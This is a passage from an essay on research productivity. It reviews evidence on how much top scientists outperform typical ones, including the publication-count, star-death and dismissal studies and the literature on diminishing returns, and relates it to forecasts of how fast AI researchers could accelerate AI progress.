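Until someone collects better data, the case for a hard limit rests mostly on analogies with other industries and one estimate from four companies. Whitfill and Cunningham write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

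## How far the best researchers outperform typical ones

Forecasts that put the most weight on research taste assume that the best researchers are several times as productive as the median one. The publication record is the easiest place to look for such a gap among human scientists, and the gap there is very large.

### Counting papers

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed between 1907 and 1916 in *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of chemistry research. He found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², according to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the book *The Science of Science*. Under this rule, known as Lotka's law, for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten.

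The chapter also reports a more recent count of over 15 million scientists. Fewer than 1 percent of them published at least one paper every year from 1996 to 2011, but this group produced 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. These shares probably exaggerate the group's contribution, because a paper with ten authors presumably counts towards the group's total even if only one of them belongs to it, and because requiring a paper every year for 16 years selects for prolific scientists.

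Output looks much less unequal among people who stay in research. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. The table compares their output with Lotka's law.

| | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers, by Lotka's law | 19% | 55% |
| Papers, physicists with long careers | 4% | 24% |
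| Citations, the same physicists | 7% | 33% |

All these shares are recalculations. The first row assumes that nobody writes more than 100 papers, and the other two use the curves that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to their data.

Much of the inequality in Lotka's count is therefore probably between people who made a career of publishing and people who published once or twice and then did something else, so it is weak evidence about how good any of them were at research.

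### How small advantages multiply

The physicist William Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that even among people in research laboratories, some published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they run or talk.

Shockley's explanation was that a paper requires success at many steps. A scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write well enough, learn from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and make the changes that referees ask for. Failure at any step means no paper. If the steps are independent, the rate at which someone publishes is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each one:

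publication rate ∝ h₁ · h₂ · h₃ · … · h₈

Suppose a paper requires success at eight steps, and a typical scientist succeeds at each 70 percent of the time. About 6 of her projects in 100 end in a paper (0.7^8 ≈ 0.058). A colleague who is 25 percent better at every step succeeds at each 87.5 percent of the time and gets about 34 papers from 100 projects, roughly six times as many. A fiftyfold gap requires only that one scientist be 28 percent better than typical at every step and another 22 percent worse.

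The multiplication also explains why Shockley found a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve.

In this model, a weakness at one step reduces a researcher's total output. Someone who is half as good as a colleague at choosing problems, and equally good at everything else, publishes half as much. Choosing problems badly would likewise reduce the output of an AI that wrote and revised papers perfectly.

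Shockley thought the pattern reflected "some fairly fundamental mental attribute", but his model explains the pattern without one. The model also suggests that paper counts overstate differences in research ability, since five of its eight steps are about getting a result into print. The two people with the fiftyfold gap differ only about fourfold over the first three steps, which produce something worth publishing.

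### Luck and the personal factor

Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor paper. Sinatra and colleagues instead measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years, and tried to separate the scientist's contribution to that impact from chance.

In their first model, every physicist draws each paper's citations from the same distribution, and those who write more papers simply get more chances at a big one. This didn't fit the data. The physicists with the most-cited papers also had a consistent record of well-cited ones, which chance alone couldn't explain. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each physicist a personal factor, Q:

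citations of a paper = Q · p

Here p is the potential of the project, which is a matter of luck, and everyone draws it from the same distribution. Q is how much a scientist tends to raise or lower that potential. (It differs from the q of the growth equation, which concerns progress rather than citations.) Sinatra and colleagues estimate Q by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citations across all their papers, so a single highly cited paper makes little difference. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

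By their estimates, one standard deviation of luck multiplies a paper's citations by about 2.6, compared with about 1.6 for Q. On a logarithmic scale, luck accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation between single papers. Most of the luck averages out over a career of dozens of papers.

The factor of 1.6 is close to the 1.5 that the AI Futures Project uses for research taste. A physicist at the 99.9th percentile would have a Q about 4.1 times the median, and the project's forecasters put a top AI researcher's taste at 4 to 4.35 times the median. The match may well be a coincidence, since citations per paper in physics and progress per experiment in AI are different measures, but it makes the forecasters' figures look less arbitrary.

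In the model, how many ordinary researchers one excellent researcher is worth also depends heavily on how their work is measured. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that a physicist with a Q of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before one of them can be expected to reach 30 citations. If a physicist with a Q of 10 writes the same number, the best one should reach 250. Measured by total citations, the stronger physicist is worth about eight of the weaker ones.

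The gap is far larger when physicists are judged by their single best paper. If the weaker physicist writes twice as many papers, their best paper gains only seven citations. The fitted curve, when extended, implies that researchers with a Q of 1.2 would have to write hundreds of thousands of papers, or thousands of careers' worth, to produce one with 250 citations. That figure depends on the extreme tail of the curve, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain.

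The number of ordinary researchers needed to replace a very good one therefore depends on how a field advances. If AI software improves through many small gains that add up, a fairly modest number can replace one, but if it depends on a few breakthroughs, the number needed may be extremely large.

### Does the factor stay the same?

A personal factor such as Q is useful as a measure of ability only if it stays stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95 percent of them, the change in Q was no larger than chance would produce.

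They also found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of early success to bring more success. Sinatra and colleagues found that papers published after a scientist's breakthrough did no better than those published before it, which suggests that fame alone does not strongly increase citations. Cumulative advantage could still work through the number of papers. Later in their careers, high-impact physicists publish almost three times as many papers per year as at the start, perhaps partly because early success brought them money and students.

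Other results fit a constant Q less well. Sinatra and colleagues measured Q over a moving window of 30 papers, and for a quarter of the physicists it varied slightly more than chance would predict. They also used each physicist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40 papers. (A scientist has an h-index of 15 if 15 of their papers have at least 15 citations each.) The true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71 percent of the physicists. If Q were constant and the error margins were accurate, that figure should have been about 95 percent.

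The sample also includes only 2,887 of the 236,884 physicists in a database, and it excludes those who left the field early. Sinatra and colleagues report similar results with looser criteria and in six other disciplines, but none of their data can show whether Q was stable for young scientists who published a few papers and quit.

Even if Q were perfectly stable, it might not measure ability, because a physicist who spends forty years at a famous university also has a stable advantage. In *New study*, a Northeastern University article about the research, Sinatra says that Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how the scientific community perceives the scientist's output. She adds that it may reflect where someone works and studied, and even their gender. Citations reflect credit, so what a field loses when a star scientist dies may be a better guide to what that person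 contributed.

### Talent before the career begins

One way around this problem is to measure talent before anyone has a reputation. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth a total of 42 points. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

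Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from the same country and adjusted for the year they competed. The last column of the table shows their results scaled up to a full standard deviation.

| Later achievement | Share of all contestants | Effect of one more point | Effect of 11 more points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | +11 percentage points |
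| Mathematics publications | | +2.6% | +33% |
| Citations of them | | +4.3% | +59% |
| Speaker at the main international congress | 1% | +0.1 percentage points | +1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points | +0.33 percentage points |

Everyone in the sample was already among the best young mathematicians in their country, yet differences between them still mattered decades later. The effect was proportionally largest for the rarest achievements. Scoring eleven more points raised the chance of a doctorate by about 50% of the average rate, and the chance of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, by more than 100% of the average rate.

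Some of the effect on publications comes from career choice. Most contestants never took a doctorate in mathematics, so high scorers could publish more on average just because they are more likely to become mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule partly address this by comparing only those who did take a doctorate. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading mathematics departments. But only 145 gold medallists had doctorates, and only about nine people in the whole sample (0.2 percent) won a Fields Medal, so the exact multiple is unreliable.

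A high score might also help in itself, by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule say they can't test this directly.

Circumstances matter a great deal. Olympiad contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 percent fewer papers than contestants with the same score from rich countries, and received 56 percent fewer citations. Their publication records would make them look like weaker researchers despite their equal scores.

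It is also unclear how far results from mathematics apply to other fields. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) matched medallists from five science olympiads with the winners of 126 major prizes. About one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won one of these prizes, compared with one in 862 people with an undergraduate degree from Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. Yet chemistry olympiad contestants had won only one of the prizes, and biology contestants none. Like AI research, both fields depend heavily on experiments. However, three members of OpenAI's founding team had competed in olympiads.

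Broader measures of talent are weaker predictors. Agarwal and colleagues cite research from Finland in which people in the top tenth on an army intelligence test were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to become inventors, when the average chance was 1 percent. Family background can matter more than test scores. In an American study that Agarwal and Gaule cite, children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

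### What AI researchers think of their best colleagues

No comparable record exists for AI companies, which keep much of their work secret, so forecasters have asked researchers for their opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person.

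The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, the median was 3.25.

They calculated their other figure, a 2.5-fold gain from replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers, rather than taking it from anyone's answer. They assumed the actual staff are halfway, in proportional terms, between an all-median company and an all-best one, and took the square root of 6.25.

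The eight people surveyed are a tiny sample, and as friends of the two forecasters, they may share the forecasters' views. They were also judging a hypothetical company. The AI Futures Project's later survey of taste had only 12 respondents, so its finding that a standard deviation of taste is worth about the same near the top as lower down (a ratio of 0.95 to 1.01) could easily be wrong.

The answer of 6.25 implies that individual researchers differ by much more than 6.25 times, because it describes the speed of a whole company, and research speeds up by much less than the increase in labour. With Davidson and Houlden's median parameters, a company whose researchers were each worth fifty median ones would progress only 3.2 times as fast. For it to progress 6.25 times as fast, each researcher would have to be worth about 450. Either the respondents ignored diminishing returns, or they believe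 that better researchers also get more out of the same compute, as in the equation where quality multiplies everything.

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the very high pay of top AI researchers as further evidence. In the past, pay has understated differences in output. Shockley found that the best-paid people in laboratories earned at most 50 to 100 percent more than their peers, while their output differed by far more. Pay at AI companies may now overstate the differences, if companies are paying partly to keep famous researchers away from competitors.

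A direct test of judgment would be better evidence than opinions or salaries. In 2026 Anthropic published one called TASTE, which measures how often a person or model picks the recorded favorite from two research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers score 77 percent. The best AI model, Fable 5, scored 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. The test can rank people and models, but it doesn't measure how much faster a company would advance if its researchers scored 90 percent instead of 77. The recorded favorite also isn't necessarily the proposal that would have worked better.

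### How much room is left above the best

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to become at least 1,000 times as good as the best humans at choosing experiments. They see no sign that returns to ability fade near the top of the human range, and they argue that the range is unlikely to end exactly at the best living person. They guess that the best possible human is about as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary colleagues, much as one might guess that the Great Pyramid, which has lasted for millennia, will probably last some more millennia. They call this guess highly speculative. They expect AI to go well beyond the best possible human, because minds can differ in many more ways than human brains do.

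We can learn little about this from the human data, as Shockley's model illustrates. In the earlier example, a typical scientist clears each step 70 percent of the time, and the best scientist about 89 percent. A researcher who never failed at any step would publish only 2.5 times as much as the best human.

If research were harder, and everyone's chance of clearing each step were half as large, the typical scientist would clear each step 35 percent of the time and the best about 45 percent. The ratio between any two people's output would stay the same, including the fiftyfold gap between the strongest and the weakest. But a perfect researcher would publish more than 600 times as much as the best human.

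## What happens to science when a star researcher is lost

A scientist's publication record includes discoveries that somebody else would soon have made. Economists have therefore studied what a star adds by looking at how a field changes when the star is suddenly gone.

### Why economists study unexpected deaths

Scientists who work with star researchers publish more than those who don't, but the stars may not be the reason. Good scientists tend to choose each other as collaborators, and a new laboratory can raise the output of everyone who uses it. Either could explain the pattern even if the stars didn't help their collaborators.

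An unexpected death, such as one from a heart attack, avoids this problem because it is unrelated to how productive the star's collaborators were about to become. If their output falls behind that of similar scientists whose star collaborator is still alive, the death is the likely cause. Economists call this a natural experiment because chance determines who loses a collaborator.

Suppose the collaborators of stars who died go from 100 papers a year to 97, while a matched group goes from 100 to 105. The first group would presumably have reached 105 as well if the stars had lived, so the deaths reduced its output by 8 papers a year, or about 8 percent.

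The estimate covers only the effect on other people. It leaves out the papers the star would have written, which science also loses. The death of a star who worked alone and helped no one would therefore not change the result.

### The collaborators left behind

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, who stood out for their grants, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. The average star died at 57, after publishing about 140 papers and working with 47 coauthors who held posts at American medical schools.

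Azoulay and colleagues matched 96 percent of these coauthors to a coauthor of a living star. Each match was at a similar career stage and had a similar publication record and history of working with a star. They gave more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations, although this can't separate good papers from bad ones in the same journal.

After a star's death, the collaborators' weighted output fell by 8.2 percent relative to a matched comparison group. Excluding papers they wrote with the star, it fell by 5.3 percent. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned random, made-up death dates to the comparison group's stars, and the estimated effect was zero.

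The losses grew over time and became statistically clear three or four years after the death, with no sign of a recovery. Grief would probably have produced a sharp fall and then a recovery instead. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators took some years to use up the star's last ideas, and that many were affected only when they next had to apply for a grant.

Stars might also help their collaborators through influence and connections. If so, the losses should be larger when the star had sat on panels that review grant applications, or had connected many scientists who would otherwise not have known each other. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant difference in either case, though they couldn't rule out influence over journal editors. The losses also didn't differ significantly between collaborators at the star's institution and those elsewhere.

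Collaborators seemed to lose more output when they shared the star's research topics. The quarter whose work overlapped most with the star's lost about 17 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the rest. Both figures are recalculated from the published coefficients, and the difference between them is on the border of statistical significance. Losses also seemed larger when the star was more cited. Collaborators lost about 11 percent of their output when the star was among the most cited quarter of the elite, and about 3 percent otherwise, though the smaller loss could easily be due to chance.

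Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, looked more closely at how similar stars and their coauthors were. They studied 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 star-coauthor pairs. They estimated how far apart two people's expertise was from the journals each had published in, then compared close and distant coauthors with a middle group.

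| Change relative to the middle group | Close coauthors | Distant coauthors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
| Papers weighted by journal | −18.3% | No significant change |
| Papers in the top 15% by citations | −10.6% | No significant change |

Close coauthors wrote fewer papers and fewer good ones, as one would expect if they had relied on the star for ideas. Distant coauthors wrote fewer papers, but not significantly fewer of the best ones. Si and Wang attribute this to the loss of a specialist whose skills were hard to replace. For example, biologists who lose their statistician may still have good ideas but finish fewer projects.

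The evidence for the distant group is weaker. Scientists choose their coauthors, so close and distant ones may differ in other ways. A formal test also didn't confirm that losses are smallest in the middle, though the middle group's own paper count hardly changed after the death. But both studies suggest that losing a star most harms the work of people with similar interests.

### Adding up the spillover

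A loss of 5 to 8 percent sounds small, but a star has many collaborators. Multiplying the 47 coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* by the average loss gives the total spillover:

without joint papers: 47 × 0.053 = 2.5 collaborators

with joint papers: 47 × 0.082 = 3.9 collaborators

When a star died, the collaborators together lost about as much output as two and a half to four of them would normally produce. Nearly half of the loss fell on the quarter of collaborators whose research was closest to the star's.

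The stars had published about 140 papers each when they died, only about 1.6 times the average collaborator's 88, and they had been working about eight years longer. On these numbers, a star contributed more by helping other people than by writing papers.

That comparison is rough. If two collaborators would have written a paper together, the sum counts its loss twice. Paper counts also don't reflect how important the star's own papers were. The collaborators weren't typical scientists either, since more than a quarter of them and their matches belonged to the elite group.

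The total could also be too low, because it includes only coauthors at American medical schools. Si and Wang's sample has 147 coauthors per star, partly because they searched more widely and partly because their stars were unusually prolific, often publishing more than 20 papers a year.

A measure of researcher quality should include this help to others, because the sum suggests that leaving it out could seriously undervalue a star. But the sum covers only people who had worked with the star, and everyone else responded very differently to the loss.

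### Outsiders move in

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 elite life scientists who were still active. The main results were similar whether the death was sudden or followed a long illness.

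They first had to define each star's field. For each paper the star's laboratory published in the last five years of the star's life, they used software from a medical database to find other papers on the same subject, by any author. Each group of papers was a subfield, and this produced 3,076 subfields. One was built from a 1998 paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores, for which the software found 72 related articles. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

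After a star researcher died, collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the star's subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the other scientists' increase outweighed the collaborators' decline.

If a subfield would have produced 100 papers a year had its star lived, not counting the star's own, collaborators would have written 11 of them and other scientists 89. After the star's death, the collaborators write about 9 and the others about 97, for a total of between 105 and 106. Azoulay and colleagues' direct estimate of the total increase is 5.2 percent, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 11 percent. If the star had been writing five papers a year, the increase would roughly offset the loss of those papers.

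The additional papers were also unusually successful. The table shows how the number of papers by non-collaborators changed at each citation level, compared with all biomedical papers of the same year.

| Citations, compared with papers of the same year | Change in the number of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
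| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are small enough to be chance, so almost all of the growth was in well-cited work. Most of it came from scientists who had done little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but used newer ideas and mostly didn't build on papers from the subfield.

Why outsiders had stayed away is unclear. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on grant review panels in the five years before they died, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to compete with a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. In line with this, non-collaborators published 13 percent more after the death of a star with above-average citations, but only about 4 percent more after the death of a less cited one.

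A star's collaborators may also keep newcomers out. For the most eminent stars, work by outsiders grew more when few of the star's collaborators held positions of influence, and in subfields where scientists agreed less on questions and methods. These are only correlations, and some of the differences are not statistically significant.

### What eminence can't tell us

These results make it harder to infer from a scientist's fame how much they sped up their field. Suppose a biologist discovers what a gene does, and a thousand later papers cite the discovery. If another laboratory would have found the same thing two years later, the biologist gave the field a two-year head start. The citation count would be the same if nobody else would have made the discovery for fifty years.

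The most eminent stars also left the largest gap for outsiders to fill. Some of their citations may therefore reflect how much of the subfield they occupied, as well as how much they improved it. Stars might also have slowed their subfields towards the end of their lives by discouraging people with newer ideas. Growth after a star's death was largest where the star's research had been losing momentum.

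Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers' total output hadn't changed, because they wrote less elsewhere when they moved into the dead star's subfield. The subfield made up for its loss by drawing effort from other subfields, and nobody measured what those lost. The recovery therefore doesn't show that science does better without its stars.

For science as a whole, the balance looks more like this:

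net loss = star's own work + collaborators' lost work − any improvement in the newcomers' work

The newcomers wrote no more papers than before, so they could offset the loss only by writing better or more useful ones. Their success in the top 1 percent suggests that some did, but we don't know how good their papers in other subfields would have been.

The study also can't measure what a star contributed over a whole career, because it only compares the years before and after the death. A scientist who created a subfield at 35 and dominated it at 60 could have been very valuable overall, even if newcomers brought fresh ideas after the scientist died. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' net contribution was probably positive.

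### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

Deaths remove one scientist at a time, but the Nazi government dismissed many at once. In April 1933, it passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, it had dismissed about 15 percent of the researchers at German universities. The physicists, chemists and mathematicians who left included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann.

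Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, collected records of all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. During this period, the government dismissed between 13 and 18 percent of the people in each subject. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, and Waldinger used this difference to study the scientists who stayed.

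Losing colleagues in the same department had no detectable effect on the output of the scientists who remained, including when those colleagues shared their specialism, such as theoretical physics. In the published version, *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger concludes that even very high-quality scientists didn't affect the productivity of their local peers.

According to the 2008 draft, a scientist of average quality who lost a coauthor of average quality became 12.5 percent less productive in physics and 16.5 percent less productive in chemistry. Productivity fell only among scientists who had published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years.

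These losses are larger than the 5 to 8 percent in *Superstar Extinction*, although the average dismissed coauthor was not a star. One likely reason is that many of the partnerships in that American study were slight. Half of the collaborators had written only one paper with the star, and their last joint paper was on average nine years old. Yet *Superstar Extinction* found no significantly larger losses among recent partners, so the two studies' results conflict on whether a partnership has to be active for its loss to do harm.

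In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reports that the quality of a department was very important for how its doctoral students fared, even though it didn't affect professors' output. His explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their own university. This fits the American evidence, in which a star's death had less effect on older collaborators and no detectable effect on those more than 25 years into their careers. A study that covers only established scientists will therefore miss part of what a star contributes.

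Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings and equipment. He used the dismissals to measure the first and the Allied bombing of German universities in the Second World War to measure the second. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. The loss of star scientists was especially damaging.

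This estimate includes the missing scientists' own work, which the estimates for colleagues and collaborators leave out. It is therefore closer to the total value of a researcher, but it measures the loss to the place the scientists left. Einstein and von Neumann continued their research in the United States, so Germany's loss was not entirely a loss to science.

Applying the comparison between people and equipment to AI companies would also be risky. A theoretical physicist in 1933 could work almost anywhere with paper and a library, but AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and losing those chips could have a much larger effect.

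### When ordinary inventors lose a partner

Losing a researcher who isn't a star can also cause losses like the ones in these studies. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study inventors who held American patents. Most were far less eminent than the scientists in the other studies. The sample in their 2015 draft included 4,714 inventors who died early, which their online appendix defines as dying at 60 or younger.

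Jaravel and colleagues found that eight years after an inventor died, the inventor's former collaborators earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down by 15 percent. They ruled out disruption at the firm and the loss of a more able collaborator's guidance as the main causes. They concluded that people who work together for years become more productive as a team, and that this advantage disappears when one of them dies.

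This makes it harder to use such losses to measure a star's talent. If partners of ordinary inventors lose 15 percent, then some of what star scientists' partners lose could also come from the end of a good working relationship. Azoulay and colleagues have some evidence against this in their sample, where long-standing partners didn't lose significantly more than casual ones. When a star dies, partners may mainly lose the star's ideas if the partnership was loose, and the teamwork if it was close.

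### When new colleagues arrive

Star arrivals should be more relevant to AI than departures, because an AI company would be adding researchers. But arrivals are harder to study, because a department that hires a star may have just received a large donation and would have improved even without the hire.

In one case where new researchers joined academic departments almost at random, peers benefited their colleagues in ways that went beyond writing papers together. But Waldinger found no such benefit among the German professors. He also cites research on economics and finance faculties in which colleagues appeared to help each other in the 1970s and 1980s but to do harm in the 1990s. He thinks that specialisation and cheaper communication have made it less important who works nearby. The effect of new colleagues therefore probably depends on the field and the period, and no single figure could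 reasonably apply to AI research.

### From one star to thousands

These studies can neither confirm nor refute the forecasters' estimate that a top AI researcher has about four times the taste of a median one, because that estimate concerns what each gets out of their own experiments. Spillovers can be small even when people's own output differs greatly. If a researcher were ten times as productive as average but didn't help anyone else, their death wouldn't change their collaborators' output.

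The arrival of outsiders suggests that some discoveries are only delayed when a star dies. This evidence is indirect, because the newcomers brought different ideas and may never have found what the star would have found. If a discovery would have come three years later without the star, the star's contribution is to make it happen three years sooner.

If a star researcher only makes discoveries three years sooner than others would have, those years can still matter a great deal to a forecast of how fast AI will improve, even though they may hardly matter over a century of economic growth. If each discovery depends on the one before, saving three years on each of ten discoveries puts a field thirty years ahead.

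Replacement also works only while replacements are available. When one star dies, newcomers can move over from neighbouring subfields, so the loss to the subfield is small. If every subfield lost its stars at once, replacements would be much harder to find. Multiplying the small loss from one death by the number of stars would therefore underestimate the value of all of them.

If an AI company ran thousands of copies of an excellent researcher, many of them could make each discovery, so each copy would probably add much less than a single star researcher does.

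The people who fill the gap left by a star are about as good as those already in science, so losing a star is different from replacing the whole workforce with better researchers. None of the deaths, dismissals or arrivals comes close to testing the effect of such a replacement.

Outsiders' reluctance to challenge a star may be more directly relevant. If the reputation of the few people who allocate an AI company's compute discourages others from proposing alternatives, the company could miss good ideas even though its leaders have excellent taste. The same could happen if one highly regarded AI chose the direction for all the others.

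## Why each added human researcher contributes less

Suppose a field doubles its number of researchers and progress becomes only 40 percent faster. Some of the newcomers may be duplicating their colleagues' work. They may also be less able, because the field had already hired the best candidates. Or the problems may have become harder, so the original researchers would have slowed down even if nobody had joined them.

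These explanations have different implications for AI. A million copies of one AI would all be equally able, so the quality of the workforce wouldn't fall as it grew. But the copies could still repeat each other's work, and they would face the same hard problems as people. If weaker recruits explain much of the decline in output per human researcher, adding AI researchers should help more than adding people has.

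### Eighteen times as many researchers

The standard evidence for the decline comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. In almost every case, effort was rising substantially and research productivity was falling sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so output per researcher has halved a little over four times.

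Duplicated work alone can't explain this. If λ were 0.5 and chips had not become harder to improve, 18 times as many researchers would have made progress 4.2 times as fast. Progress didn't speed up, so something else must have slowed it by about the same factor. Duplication could account for the whole record only if λ were zero, meaning that the extra researchers achieved nothing. Weaker recruits could account for it only if they, too, contributed nothing.

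In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 3.1, which means that each doubling of productivity cuts the growth rate a constant research workforce can achieve to about a ninth of what it was. The ratio λ/β is then 0.32, almost the same as the one MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

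For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure the number of researchers indirectly. They divide investment in research and other intellectual property by the average pay of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of typical graduates the money could have hired. This partly adjusts for quality, because a scientist who earns $400,000 counts as four researchers if a typical graduate earns $100,000.

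The adjustment fails when graduates in general become less able. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people at $100,000 each and later replaces them with 2,000 people who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. The laboratory still has the same total ability and spends the same $100 million. But if the average graduate has also become half as able and now earns $50,000, dividing spending by the average graduate's wage gives 2,000 researchers, up from 1,000. Their total output hasn't changed, so research seems to have become half as productive.

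Ekerdt and Wu (2024) make this criticism algebraically in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. The right divisor for research spending would be the pay for a fixed amount of ability, which nobody observes. Their own count of American researchers has grown at a similar rate to the wage-adjusted figure, as one would expect if the adjustment mostly turns spending back into a headcount.

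Some researchers dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort and coauthors, examines more than four decades of American firms' research spending, patents and growth. According to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, the study found that firms get, if anything, more ideas per dollar than they used to, and are about as good as ever at turning ideas into growth. However, patents are an awkward measure of ideas because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. The finding also doesn't explain the record for computer chips, where the measure of progress is chip density.

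### Estimating the parallel exponent

Economists have often estimated λ from historical data, with very mixed results. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the estimates in a meta-analysis. Erdil and colleagues summarise the result as fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, meaning a λ well below 1. They add that a companion analysis by the same pair found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, meaning a small β. The calculation from Bloom and colleagues' data has the opposite pattern, with a λ of 1 and a large β.

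Two estimates of λ can disagree because data from steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. A λ of 1 and a β of 2 fit these figures, but so do a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1. The two pairs would give different results only if the number of researchers suddenly changed. A tenfold jump would make progress 10 times as fast if λ is 1, and 3.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

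AI taking over research would be a jump of this kind, so data from decades of steady growth can be good evidence about r but poor evidence about how much research would speed up at the start.

Real growth is never perfectly steady, so it should be possible to separate λ from β with enough data. One reason this usually fails, according to Erdil and colleagues, is that it is often unclear whom to count. For a chess program, the relevant researchers might be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The smaller group usually grows much faster in a new field because it starts from almost nothing. Another reason is that other inputs, such as computing power, tend to grow along with the workforce, and anyone who leaves them out of a model will credit researchers with progress that came from better machines.

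Progress is hard to measure too. One set of estimates puts China's productivity growth from 1978 to 2004 at 3.6 percent a year and another puts it at roughly zero, largely because they use different figures for the country's output. Assumptions about random fluctuations can also substantially change the estimate of λ.

Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research input should at least explain progress better than assuming a λ of zero. Often no available measure passes this test. This means that the data are often too weak to distinguish a λ of 0.4 from one of 0.8, not that researchers don't matter.

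The values in AI forecasts are therefore mostly judgments. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.5, though only for coding, and 0.4 is about the lowest value that Greenblatt and Lifland had heard of. If compute were not a limit, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 178 times as fast at 0.75 and 16 times as fast at 0.4.

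### Hiring the best people first

Weaker recruits can produce exponents in the same range even if nobody duplicates work. Suppose M people could become researchers and their ability follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest. The share of people with ability above x is (x₀/x)^k, where x₀ is the lowest ability in the population and k is the tail index. A lower k means exceptional people are more common.

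A field that hires the N best people takes everyone above some cutoff, c. The number of people above the cutoff is M · (x₀/c)^k. Setting this equal to N and solving for c gives:

c = x₀ · (M/N)^(1/k)

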